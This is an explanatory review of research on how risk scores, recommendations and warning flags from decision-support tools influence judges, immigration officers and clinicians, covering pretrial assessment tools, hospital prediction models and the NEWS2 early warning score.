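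Kentucky added a recommendation to a risk category. No judge in the study saw a number, so it can't show whether judges who knew that a defendant had 13 points out of 24, or a 20% chance of misconduct, would have been more or less open to advice. The study also measured whether judges required money bail. Some defendants pay it and go home, so the number of people kept in jail may have fallen by less than the number given money bail.

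### When a US agency removed its release recommendation

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made roughly the opposite change in 2017. ICE officers use a risk assessment tool that considers flight risk and danger when they decide whether to detain immigrants while their cases proceed. Until June 5 of that year, the tool could recommend release or detention, or refer the case to a supervisor. After that date, it could no longer recommend release.

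In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) compared decisions just before and just after the change, using a regression discontinuity based on date rather than score. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. Officers followed advice to detain almost as often as before, even though the tool now gave it in more than 90% of cases.

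The size of the fall is consistent with a strong effect of recommendations, but ICE changed several things at once. It changed how the tool scored flight risk, and Hausman could not separate the effect of the new scores from that of the new recommendations. Officers who detained more people after June 5 may have been reacting to higher risk scores. ICE also cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, so many cases that would once have gone to a supervisor with no recommendation now came with advice to detain.

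Even without those complications, ICE's change would test something different from Kentucky's. In Kentucky, judges went from having no advice to having advice to be lenient. ICE's tool replaced recommendations of release with either recommendations of detention or referrals. The fall in releases therefore combines the effect of removing recommendations of release with the effect of adding recommendations of detention.

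ICE officers also have less independence than judges. Before the change, they overrode recommendations to release well over half the time, but they almost never overrode recommendations to detain. Hausman knows of no other setting in which officials so rarely released people against a tool's advice. After the change, supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who released someone against the tool's recommendation. Being overruled is the kind of penalty for departing from advice that McLaughlin and Spiess had in mind, but officers who answer to a supervisor may also have read the new software as an order to detain more people.

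## How closely do courts follow pretrial scores and release matrices?

Dozens of US jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool for deciding whether to release someone before trial. Its scores are calculated the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own recommendations to go with them.

The PSA uses the person's age and eight facts about the charge and criminal record. Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix*, explain that these factors add up to as many as 7 points for the risk of missing court and 13 for the risk of a new arrest. The tool then converts each total into a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 6 (highest). It also flags people with a raised risk of arrest for a violent crime. The scores are already coarse, because the 14 possible totals for a new arrest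 become six scores.

The advice comes from a grid, usually called a matrix, with one score along each axis. Each cell gives a level of release or a type of bail. In New Jersey the cells are colored from green to red, according to *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022). Local judges, prosecutors and public defenders typically agree on the recommendation for each cell, based on the law, their policy goals and how many people they have the capacity to supervise.

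Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) is a project that helps courts adopt the PSA. Its *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* describes the contents of each cell as "presumptive" conditions, not recommendations, because the judge may know more about the case. But a cell that states what should normally happen is still on the decision side of the analysis–decision boundary. The guide also leaves detention out of the matrix, on the grounds that a judge should order it only after a proper hearing, though some jurisdictions include it.

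A jurisdiction new to the PSA has to fill in the cells of its matrix before it knows how often local people with each score miss court or commit crimes. The guide suggests starting with results from the places where researchers developed the tool. A first matrix therefore involves some guesswork about risk as well as a value judgment about errors.

### One defendant, two matrices

Suppose the police arrest a 21-year-old man for theft. He has a misdemeanour conviction, a felony conviction for a violent crime and a past jail term of several months, but he has never missed court and has no other case pending. Under the PSA's published weights, he scores 2 for risk of missing court and 5 for risk of a new arrest, and he gets no violence flag.

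In the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, those scores put him at the fourth of five risk levels. The recommendation is release under intensive supervision, with two meetings and two phone calls a month. In Dane County, Wisconsin, it would be cash bail, which he must pay before leaving jail. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) gives a simplified version of that county's rule for ordinary cases. The rule recommends a signature bond, which requires no money up front, if both scores are below 5, and cash bail otherwise.

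| Score for missing court | Score for a new arrest | New Orleans advice | Dane County advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | Release, intensive supervision | Cash bail |
| 4 | 4 | Release, intensive supervision | Signature bond |

The New Orleans matrix treats these two defendants alike, while Dane County's recommends bail for only one of them. Both matrices use the same predictions, so neither is more accurate. In New Orleans, a violence flag would move either defendant to the highest level, where the matrix recommends a detention hearing.

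### What the Dane County trial tested

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trial that Dane County ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Jason Hanson, a court commissioner who acted as the judge, conducted the great majority of the hearings, which typically lasted three to seven minutes. In every case he had the charges and a police affidavit, heard from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, and could look up criminal records on a computer. He also got a PSA printout, but only if the case number was even.

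According to *Triage Score* (2026), the printout contained the scores, the nine facts behind them, the past events behind those facts, and the matrix's recommendation. The lawyers also got copies. Hanson often asked them to explain why they wanted something other than what the matrix recommended, and if nobody mentioned the printout, the official who had prepared it often brought it up.

The trial therefore measured the combined effect of a clearer criminal history, the scores, the recommendation and a changed courtroom argument. Ben-Michael and colleagues can't tell which of these produced the 5.6-point rise in agreement. The Kentucky study comes closer to isolating the effect of a recommendation.

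Hanson's account suggests that the recommendation was not the main influence. He told the researchers that he looked first at the score for missing court and at recent missed dates, then at whether the person had a pending case, and then at the score for a new arrest. He gave the matrix less weight because he suspected that its advice came from a debate about community standards rather than from evidence, which is a fair description of how people write a matrix.

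People don't always know what influences them, though. Hanson also said he paid little attention to the violence flag, but he gave signature bonds to about 15% fewer flagged defendants when he had the printout. Greiner and colleagues suggest that he may have been reacting to the defendants' long criminal records, which the printout showed more clearly.

In the first year of the trial, 69% of defendants got signature bonds with the printout and 71% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Larger changes offset each other, as Hanson became more lenient towards some people with low scores for risk of a new arrest and stricter with those who scored 4 or more.

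Greiner and colleagues also report that the variance of bail amounts was about half as large with the printout, which they interpret as greater consistency. This finding is fragile because most defendants had to pay nothing, while the largest bail was $1 million. Two bails of that size in the group without the printout would be enough to produce the whole difference.

### Did the PSA make decisions more accurate?

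Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests. In their main analysis, they counted cash bail as a false positive if the person would not have been arrested again on a signature bond, and a signature bond as a false negative if the person was arrested again.

Nobody can observe what people given cash bail would have done on a signature bond, but randomisation still lets researchers estimate how the printout changed the number of errors. Suppose that 75 of every 100 defendants would avoid a new arrest on a signature bond (the numbers here are invented). That number should be about the same with and without the printout, because chance decided which cases had one. If the judge gives signature bonds to 50 of the 75 without the printout and 53 with it, false positives, the people given cash bail who would have avoided a new arrest, fall from 25 to 22. The fall would still be 3 if the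 true number were 70 or 80, so the researchers don't need to know it.

They found no significant change in false positives, false negatives or the total error rate. The printout changed a net of only about one decision in 18, so it could do little to make the judge more accurate. Greiner and colleagues' interim report also found no significant effect on missed court dates, new arrests or days in jail, but it had too few cases to rule out effects large enough to matter. Hanson had said he would be "astonished" if the PSA made no difference to such outcomes.

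Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the county had followed the matrix automatically. They could calculate only a range, because no court did this. Even so, following the matrix would have led to unnecessary cash bail much more often than the judge's decisions did, with no clear reduction in false negatives.

Whether that makes the matrix worse depends on how bad each error is. The judge alone did better if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed rearrest. Below that ratio, including whenever a missed rearrest is considered the worse error, the data are inconclusive. The matrix was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

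The result also depends on Dane County's cutoffs. If the county had recommended cash bail only at a score of 6, the same PSA scores would have produced fewer false positives and probably more false negatives. The trial is therefore evidence against using this matrix to make decisions automatically, but it doesn't show that the PSA predicts behaviour less accurately than a judge.

All these results are provisional. The 2025 analysis used only about 40% of the cases in the trial, and one person made nearly all the decisions. Hanson also thought he got better at guessing the scores in cases where he had no printout. If he did, the trial would understate how much the PSA affected him.

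### Agreement and overrides elsewhere

Studies in other courts have more cases, but most of them measure agreement, not deference.

New York City's Release Assessment predicts whether people will return to court. Scores run from 0 to 25, with higher scores meaning a better chance of returning. The tool recommends release on recognizance (a promise to return, with no bail or supervision), recommends against it, or recommends that the judge consider all options. It recommended release on recognizance in 88% of the 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023 studied in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025).

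Bechtel and colleagues studied 8,486 people in a large southeastern U.S. county that had adopted the PSA. They measured how often judges followed a pretrial officer's recommendation to release or detain. The officer consulted the matrix but could also recommend detention, which the matrix did not include, so the study measures agreement with the officer as much as with the matrix.

| Cases | Judges followed advice to release | Judges followed advice against release |
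|---|---|---|
| New York City, violent felonies | 30% | 96% |
| New York City, nonviolent felonies | 51% | 89% |
| New York City, misdemeanours | 83% | 75% |
| Southeastern county, all charges | 81% | 45% |

New York's judges were much stricter than the tool in felony cases. Some of their overrides were orders of supervised release, but they set bail or ordered detention in 41% of the violent felony cases where the tool recommended release on recognizance. In the southeastern county, judges were more lenient than the officers. The officers recommended detention for 78% of people, including about half of those with the lowest score for missing court, while judges detained 39%.

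Judges there agreed with the officers in 53% of cases, which sounds like moderate influence. But if they had ignored the officers completely and still detained 39% of people, the two would have matched by chance in

0.78 × 0.39 + 0.22 × 0.61,

or about 44% of cases. The remaining 9 percentage points might not reflect deference either, because judges and officers were looking at many of the same facts.

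A high rate of agreement with a tool's recommendations doesn't necessarily show that the tool influences judges. Bronx judges followed 72% of recommendations to release people charged with nonviolent felonies, compared with 39–43% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. But they also released a third of the people the tool recommended against releasing, while judges in those three boroughs released less than a tenth. The simplest explanation is that Bronx judges were more lenient in these cases whatever the tool recommended.

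Agreement in New York also varied with the point score, even when the recommendation was the same. Among people charged with violent felonies whom the tool recommended for release, judges released 39% of those with a perfect score of 25, 29% of those with 23 or 24, and 17% of those with 19 to 22. The top two groups differed little in risk. In earlier research cited by Goh and colleagues, 96% of people with a 25 attended every court date, compared with 93% of those with a 23 or 24. Judges may have responded to the points, or to the missed court dates and convictions that lower the score. Goh and colleagues can't tell whether judges looked at the assessment at all.

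The tool recommended release at nearly the same rate for Black and white people charged with violent felonies, but judges followed that recommendation for 26% of the Black defendants and 43% of the white ones. Controlling for charges, criminal history and other factors reduced the gap from 17 percentage points to 9.

*Detention or Dissent* (Torres, Vaughn and Williams, 2025) analysed 330 observations by researchers who watched hearings in a single New Jersey courtroom. It found that judges often departed from the PSA's recommendations. They detained most defendants or released them under the strictest monitoring, including many whom the PSA rated as lower risk. Departures were linked to signs of danger, such as already being under monitoring or facing several charges. These were detention hearings, which New Jersey holds when a prosecutor asks for detention, so the defendants were probably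 more worrying than their scores suggested. Departures are presumably less common among all defendants.

Judges give several reasons for not relying more on the PSA. Bechtel and colleagues cite interviews in which judges did not fully understand the tool and wanted to know more about defendants' personal circumstances. They also cite a survey in which a third of judges saw the loss of discretion as a weakness of the PSA, though 80% said it "always" or "often" informed their decisions. Those answers could be accurate even if the PSA rarely changed the outcome.

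### Influence that fades or varies

A tool's influence can also weaken over time. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) followed Kentucky's courts for longer after the 2011 law that recommended lenient bail. The number of people released rose only a little, and the changes in bail eroded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased. The study covers the law as a whole, so it can't show whether judges lost interest in the recommendation, the risk levels or both. But it suggests that a study of a tool's first year or two may overstate its lasting effect.

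There was a similar decline in agreement in New York. Judges followed 44% of recommendations to release people charged with violent felonies before the pandemic reached the city in March 2020, 33% by late 2020, and about 30% in 2023. This could reflect changes in the cases or in the judges' attitudes to crime, rather than a loss of trust in the tool.

Virginia provides stronger evidence of deference. In the early 2000s, its courts added a risk score to their sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies, to divert more low-risk offenders from jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that people who scored just low enough to be recommended for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than people just above the cutoff, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Since the two groups had almost the same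 score, the difference probably reflects deference to the recommendation. But judges often overrode the recommendation, as they did in Kentucky, and fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion got it.

Many of the overrides concerned young people. Youth raises the risk score, because young people reoffend more, but judges traditionally treat it as a reason for leniency. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the incarceration rate for young defendants would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but it rose by only 4. These judges may have understood the risk and disagreed with the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use it less over time. Racial disparities grew in the courts where the tool had the most influence, but not in the state as a whole.

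Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders allowed longer recommended sentences for people with high scores and offered no reduction for anyone else, but sentences fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from political blame if the person reoffended. If so, a score can lead judges to be more lenient even when the tool doesn't recommend leniency. They did not test this explanation directly, and the number of cases was fairly small.

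In Broward County, Florida, judges got scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. In *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, Bahl, Topaz and colleagues compared more than 10,000 court records from before and after the county adopted it. Judges became much less likely to confine people with low scores and much more likely to confine those with high scores. Confinement fell overall for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened because Black defendants tended to have higher scores.

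A before-and-after comparison can confuse the effect of a tool with the effects of other changes at the time. A general move towards leniency couldn't explain the Broward results by itself, though, because it would also have reduced confinement for people with high scores. Deference to the scores would produce this pattern, but judges could also have produced it by starting to pay more attention to criminal records.

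## Do clinicians respond more to a recommended treatment than to an estimated risk?

Hospitals have compared risk estimates with recommendations more deliberately than courts have. Anaesthesiologists at the University Medical Center Utrecht, in the Netherlands, first used a prediction model in an assistive format, which showed only a patient's risk, and later used the same model in a directive format, which also recommended a treatment.

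The model uses seven facts, such as age, sex, smoking and type of operation, to estimate the chance that a patient will feel sick or vomit in the 24 hours after surgery. Anaesthesiologists can lower that chance with up to four preventive treatments: three drugs and a switch to intravenous anaesthesia.

### One model in two formats

Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, describe both studies. The first was a randomised trial with 79 anaesthesiologists, who treated more than 12,000 patients. Half of them saw each patient's predicted risk on screen throughout the operation, and the rest worked as usual. The researchers randomised physicians rather than patients because someone who sees the risk for some patients may get better at guessing it for others. (Hanson, the court commissioner in Dane County, thought this had happened to him.)

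Physicians who saw the risk gave more preventive treatment to high-risk patients and slightly less to low-risk ones. In the trial's main regression, they gave 2.0 times as many treatments (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 2.4), but that ratio can't describe the average patient, because the raw counts work out at about 0.75 treatments per patient with the risk on screen and 0.66 without it. Nearly all of the increase was in the half of patients at higher risk. It was largest in the top tenth, who received about 1.5 treatments each with the risk on screen and 1.0 without it.

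Nausea was about as common with the risk on screen (41%) as without it (43%), with an odds ratio of 0.97 (0.87 to 1.10). An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups, where the odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

This is roughly what one would expect from such a small change in prescribing. In earlier trials each treatment cut the risk of nausea by about 30%, so an extra tenth of a treatment per patient should lower a 43% rate by about 1.3 percentage points (0.1 × 0.30 × 43). The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall of 10 points. They also suspected that the model's predictions were too weak or the drugs less effective than they had thought, but they couldn't tell these explanations apart.

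The hospital's ethics board had waived individual consent because the tool only gave physicians information. The information did change what high-risk patients received, though.

For the second study, the team kept the same predicted risk and added a treatment recommendation based largely on international guidelines. *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) compared patients treated before and after the change, and this time nausea fell.

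| | Risk only | Risk and recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised trial | Before-and-after comparison |
| Patients analysed | 11,613 | 1,483 |
| Extra preventive treatments | About 0.1 per patient, or 0.5 in the highest-risk tenth | 0.5 for patients identified as being at greater risk |
| Odds ratio for nausea | 0.97 (0.87 to 1.10) | 0.60 (0.43 to 0.83) |

Among high-risk patients, the odds ratio was 0.45 (0.28 to 0.72). If 43% of patients would otherwise have been sick, as in the first study, an odds ratio of 0.60 would reduce that to about 31%.

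That fall of 12 points is suspiciously large. Even if every patient had received half a treatment more, the expected fall would be about 0.5 × 0.30 × 43, or 6 points. The confidence interval includes falls as small as 4.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance, but something else at the hospital may also have changed between the two periods.

The first trial may itself have influenced prescribing in the second study. Of the 42 senior physicians in the second study, 34 had taken part in the first trial, and the team had sent them its results. They knew that a modest increase in prescribing had achieved nothing, so some may have decided to prescribe more regardless of the recommendation on the screen. The second study also covered only inpatients, whereas about a third of the patients in the first were outpatients.

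Kappen and colleagues acknowledge the problem of comparing two designs in sequence, but they think the recommendation probably caused the improvement, because both prescribing and nausea changed most in patients at higher risk. Their conclusion seems reasonable about the direction of the effect, but the studies are much weaker evidence about its size.

### The effort of using a percentage

After the first trial, the researchers asked the physicians why the percentages had made so little difference. They interviewed eight of them, then sent a survey to all 57 physicians in the trial's analysis, and 53 replied (Kappen, van Loon and colleagues, 2016, *Barriers and facilitators perceived by physicians when using prediction models in practice*).

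Most physicians relied on intuition to make decisions about nausea. A resident described forming an overall view of the patient and added, "I am not actually calculating the risk". Physicians who had seen the percentages said they used them but couldn't explain how, and one had gradually stopped using them without knowing why. To act on a 45% risk, a physician has to weigh it against each drug's side effects and decide how many drugs to give, while keeping a patient under anaesthesia. A recommendation removes most of that work. Physicians who had worked with percentages alone were more interested in recommendations than those who hadn't.

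Risk categories can also leave clinicians to work out whether a treatment is recommended. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), one of the emergency physicians who saw designs for a trauma display said that "medium risk" would only raise the question "is it recommended, or is it not?"

Albright proposed that judges may follow a recommendation because it shields them from blame, not because it saves mental effort. Few people blame an anaesthesiologist for nausea, so blame probably had little to do with the Utrecht results. The difference matters for design, because if the problem is effort, a recommendation could help even where nobody checks whether physicians follow it.

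But physicians should still make some of the effort that a recommendation saves them. The physicians complained that the model took no account of a patient's other illnesses, which can make some of the drugs risky. Dexamethasone, for example, can raise blood sugar, which matters for a patient with diabetes. Adding a recommendation doesn't make the model account for these illnesses, and it may make physicians less likely to do so themselves.

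The evidence that physicians found the percentages too much work to use is also fairly weak. It comes from what physicians remembered at the end of a trial, and the researchers couldn't tell whether effort was the problem or whether physicians didn't know how to combine the percentages with their own experience. The researchers expect bare probabilities to work better in specialties where physicians already reason with them.

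Researchers had recommended the directive format long before this, some in editorials and others in systematic reviews that compared many decision support systems to see which features were associated with success. Those reviews compared systems for different diseases in different hospitals, so a system that gave recommendations might have succeeded for some other reason. As late as 2018, Kappen and colleagues wrote that there was "hardly any empirical evidence" for favoring the directive format, and they knew of no earlier study that had compared the two formats using one model in one hospital.

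### Biased advice, phrased two ways

The Utrecht recommendations agreed with accepted guidelines, so following them more closely was presumably good for patients. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of bad advice in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*.

In an online experiment, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man with a mental health emergency. For each call, they chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described him as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

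Some participants got no advice. The others got advice from a language model, GPT-2, in either an unbiased version or one that the researchers had trained to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. About 2,000 short example sentences were enough to make the trained version consistently biased. The advice was either a recommendation to call for police or medical help, or a flag marking the call for risk of violence. In cases where the recommendation would have been medical help, participants in the flag group saw no flag.

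Participants without advice showed no clear bias. With biased recommendations, the odds that clinicians would call the police were 1.54 times as high for an African-American man as for a Caucasian man, and 1.49 times as high for a Muslim man as for a man whose religion the summary didn't mention. The ratios for non-experts were 1.55 and 1.72. With biased flags, none of the four ratios differed clearly from 1.

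The next table shows how much the advice itself mattered. Each figure compares the odds of calling the police when the advice supported calling them with the odds when it didn't.

| Participants and model | Recommendation | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts, unbiased model | 2.87 | 1.18 |
| Non-experts, biased model | 3.82 | 0.99 |

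If clinicians call the police 40% of the time when the model recommends medical help, an odds ratio of 2.8 means they call the police about 65% of the time when it recommends calling the police.

These figures explain why only the recommendations passed on the bias. A biased model affects decisions only if people follow it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model recommends calling the police for 60% of African-American men and 30% of Caucasian men in identical situations. If each recommendation raises the chance of a police call by 25 percentage points, the model creates a racial gap in police calls of 0.30 × 25, or 7.5 points.

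So the flags seem to have protected people mainly by having little influence on them. Non-experts barely responded to the unbiased flags either, and so would have missed out on good advice. More encouragingly, clinicians did respond to the unbiased flags (odds ratio 1.57, confidence interval 1.04 to 2.38) and not to the biased ones. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have found the biased model unreasonable because it pointed to the police more often overall. However, a rough calculation from the confidence intervals suggests that the difference between 1.57 and 0.87 is only borderline statistically significant.

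The racial disparity in clinicians' decisions was 1.54 with biased recommendations and 1.12 with biased flags, but by the same calculation this difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for religion, where the figures were 1.49 and 0.79, and strongest for the basic finding that people followed biased recommendations more than biased flags.

The large effect of wording is surprising because the instructions were to call the police about any man at risk of violence, so a flag already implied the action. In Manzey and colleagues' space-capsule experiment, where a diagnosis also implied a single repair, students relied on the diagnosis about as much as on the advice. Perhaps the flag had less influence because participants could judge the danger for themselves from the summary. The formats also differed in more than wording, since the recommendation groups got advice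 on every call, while the flag groups saw nothing on calls that the model classified as safe. A flag is also a risk band with only two values, so the experiment didn't test how people would respond to a percentage.

### Recommendations that arrive after the decision

An experiment on simulated pediatric trauma cases can easily be misread as evidence in favor of recommendations. Mastrianni and colleagues asked 35 trauma providers, mostly surgeons and emergency physicians, to work through 12 timed cases. A recorded voice described each patient for about 90 seconds, and participants decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed neurosurgery.

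They worked without support in three cases. In another three, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the last six, the display also showed a risk prediction and a recommendation after the voice had finished.

With information and a recommendation, the odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times those with no support (1.21 to 2.70). With information alone, they were 1.26 times those with no support (0.79 to 1.98), which could be chance. The direct comparison between the two displays gave an odds ratio of 1.44 in favor of including the recommendation (0.96 to 2.14), which could also be chance. So although only the display with a recommendation was clearly better than no support, these results don't establish that it was better than information alone.

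The timing makes the recommendation an even less likely cause. In 134 of the 408 decisions in the recommendation cases, participants had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. Participants who settled on an answer while the voice was still speaking were right 64% of the time in the recommendation cases and 55% of the time in the information-only cases. The two displays were identical up to that point, so much of the advantage existed before anybody saw a recommendation. This early difference might be chance, or participants who expected a recommendation may have waited for it in harder cases and answered only the easier ones early.

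Participants switched from a wrong answer to the right one only 15 times after seeing a correct recommendation. The researchers also did not find that participants did clearly worse when the recommendation was wrong, which would be expected if they were simply following it.

The researchers also chose how accurate the advice was. They took the correct answers and changed a quarter of them, so the advice was right 75% of the time, while unaided participants were right about 56% of the time. Participants who deferred to the advice would therefore tend to improve, but deferring to advice that was right 50% of the time would have made their decisions less accurate. The experiment also couldn't have isolated the effect of advice, even with many more participants, because the recommendation always came with a risk prediction that the information-only display lacked.

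In their comments, some participants said that a recommendation they disagreed with made them stop and think, and 12 said they ignored the recommendations. A surgeon objected that "many of these decisions are based on values and not data" and wanted to know whose recommendations the system had learned from. Participants raised fewer worries about the information display, which one expected to be "pretty objective", although someone has to choose which findings it highlights.

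### When doctors adapt the advice

In the most recent direct comparison, the most directive format did best, even though its advice was poor. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied 228 critical care physicians in the United States in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

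The researchers' model finds past patients who resemble the current one and ranks 12 combinations of fluids and vasopressors by the death rate among the patients who received each. The physicians worked through four to six difficult cases, including one without the model's help. For the other cases, the researchers randomly showed them the treatment with the lowest estimated death rate, two or three options to consider, or up to three to avoid. Five experts had rated every possible choice in advance.

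| Advice | Physicians chose a best-rated treatment | Expected result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did significantly better when given a single recommendation than when told which options to avoid. They did not do significantly better or worse with any format than with no advice, though the difference for the single recommendation came close to significance (p = 0.077).

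Physicians shown a recommendation chose the exact treatment it named in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. Many avoided bad decisions by following poor advice only in part. They chose a neighbouring treatment, for instance by accepting the recommended fluids but changing the vasopressors, and these compromises were among the best-rated choices far more often than treatments further from the recommendation. Sivaraman and colleagues think that a simple recommendation that clashed with a physician's own plan prompted the physician to look at the patient again, while a list of options took up the physician's attention. A few comments support this, including one from a physician who "felt like someone else was watching over me".

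This result looks different from those of the cockpit experiments, in which a wrong command display did the most harm. The physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case, far longer than a pilot has in a stall. They could also follow a sepsis treatment recommendation partway, whereas the crisis-line participants had to choose between the police and medical help, and a pilot can't combine the remedies for ice on the wings and ice on the tail. The result may therefore apply better to setting bail amounts or loan sizes than to choosing between release and detention.

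The experiment had no group that saw only an estimated risk, so it compares only kinds of advice. A smaller study by members of the same team, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026), did include such a display. In it, 25 physicians thought aloud while using several designs, including one that showed only a risk of death and one that gave a direct recommendation. Each design was used for only five or six decisions on each case, so the study can describe how physicians reasoned but can't show which design they followed more.

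One of its designs shows how easily an assistive format can become directive. Physicians could select a treatment and see the predicted risk for similar patients who had received it. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that a physician could infer a recommendation when one treatment had a clearly lower risk than the rest. If a physician cares only about survival, the treatment with the lowest predicted death rate is the recommendation, even though the display contains only predictions and so seems to offer analysis rather than a decision. A single risk of death that doesn't vary with the treatment leaves much more for the physician to work out.

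### When more deference is worth having

Recommendations, good or bad, seem to change clinicians' decisions more than risk estimates or flags do. Whether this helps patients depends on the cases in which the clinician and the tool disagree, because advice can't change a decision that already matches it.

Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 70 of 100 cases, and the tool is also right in 55 of those. Only the doctor is right in the other 15. The table shows what happens if she defers to the tool in a fifth of their disagreements, as she might if shown only a score, or in three-fifths, as she might if given a recommendation. All the numbers are invented.

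| Tool is right in | Only the tool is right in | Change in correct decisions if she gives way in 20% of disagreements | Change if she gives way in 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 cases | 20 cases | +1 | +3 |
| 65 cases | 10 cases | −1 | −3 |

Adding recommendations triples both the gain from the better tool and the loss from the worse one. A hospital therefore can't tell whether to add them unless it knows which kind of tool it has, and a tool that was accurate where its developers tested it may be less accurate elsewhere. In records of 6,928 patients, for example, the sepsis model's recommendations scored better overall than what the treating doctors had done, but this advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case, where doctors most want help.

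The table assumes that the doctor defers to the tool equally often whether it is right or wrong. If she can tell good advice from bad, a recommendation does better than these figures suggest. The table also counts every error as equally bad. Doctors weigh errors differently, and a recommendation takes over some of that judgment. When the Utrecht trial began, the typical physician said that a patient needed preventive treatment once the risk of nausea reached 30%, but the middle half of those assigned to see the percentages gave thresholds from 20% to 50%. Two of them could therefore agree that a patient's risk was 35% and still disagree about whether to treat. A recommendation applies the same threshold to every patient. Kappen and colleagues concluded that a hospital that wants to eliminate nausea should set its thresholds lower and accept that more patients will get the drugs, including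 many who would never have been sick.

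## How do colour-coded warnings change what clinicians do?

Nurses on hospital wards measure patients' vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure, several times a day. Many hospitals use a colour-coded chart or screen to show which patients are getting worse. The colours draw attention to abnormal readings and often come with a rule about what to do next, such as calling a doctor. Most studies test the colour and the rule together, so it is hard to tell which one changes what staff do.

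### How NEWS2 turns vital signs into a call for help

The Royal College of Physicians (2017) revised the National Early Warning Score, which most hospitals in Britain's National Health Service already used. The revised version, NEWS2, is for patients aged 16 or over who aren't pregnant. A nurse records six vital signs. Each gets 0 points if it is in the normal range and up to 3 if it is far outside it, and a patient who needs extra oxygen gets another 2. The total, from 0 to 20, puts the patient in a low (0 to 4), medium (5 or 6) or high (7 or more) risk band.

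Suppose a patient is breathing fast and has fairly low blood pressure, and the pulse then rises by one beat per minute.

| Vital sign | First reading | Points | Second reading | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation, without extra oxygen | 97% | 0 | 97% | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 98 | 2 | 98 | 2 |
| Pulse (beats per minute) | 90 | 0 | 91 | 1 |
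| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 37.5°C | 0 | 37.5°C | 0 |
| **Total** | | **4** | | **5** |

The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) lists what staff must do at each total. At 4, a nurse must assess the patient, repeat the measurements at least every four to six hours, and decide whether to do anything more. At 5, the nurse must tell the medical team immediately, request an urgent assessment and repeat the measurements at least every hour. At 7, the patient needs continuous monitoring and an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills.

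One extra heartbeat per minute can therefore mean that a rule, rather than the nurse, determines whether to call a doctor. That rule makes "medium risk" a recommendation, although the label sounds like analysis. Staff can still override the recommendation, and the College recommends that they record their reasons for not acting, much as Kentucky's judges had to give a reason for setting money bail.

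The colours, by contrast, mark individual readings on the chart, with warmer tones for readings that score more points. The extra heartbeat only moves the pulse into a slightly warmer row, while the cutoff for the total score causes the large change in the required response.

In 2017 the College changed both the colours and part of the rule, for separate reasons. It replaced red, amber and green with softer tones because of concerns about colour blindness, but kept the cutoffs at 5 and 7. It also reduced the urgency of the response to a single reading worth 3 points, because such a reading had proved a less specific warning sign than a total score of 5. Because the changes came together, a comparison of hospitals before and after the revision couldn't separate their effects.

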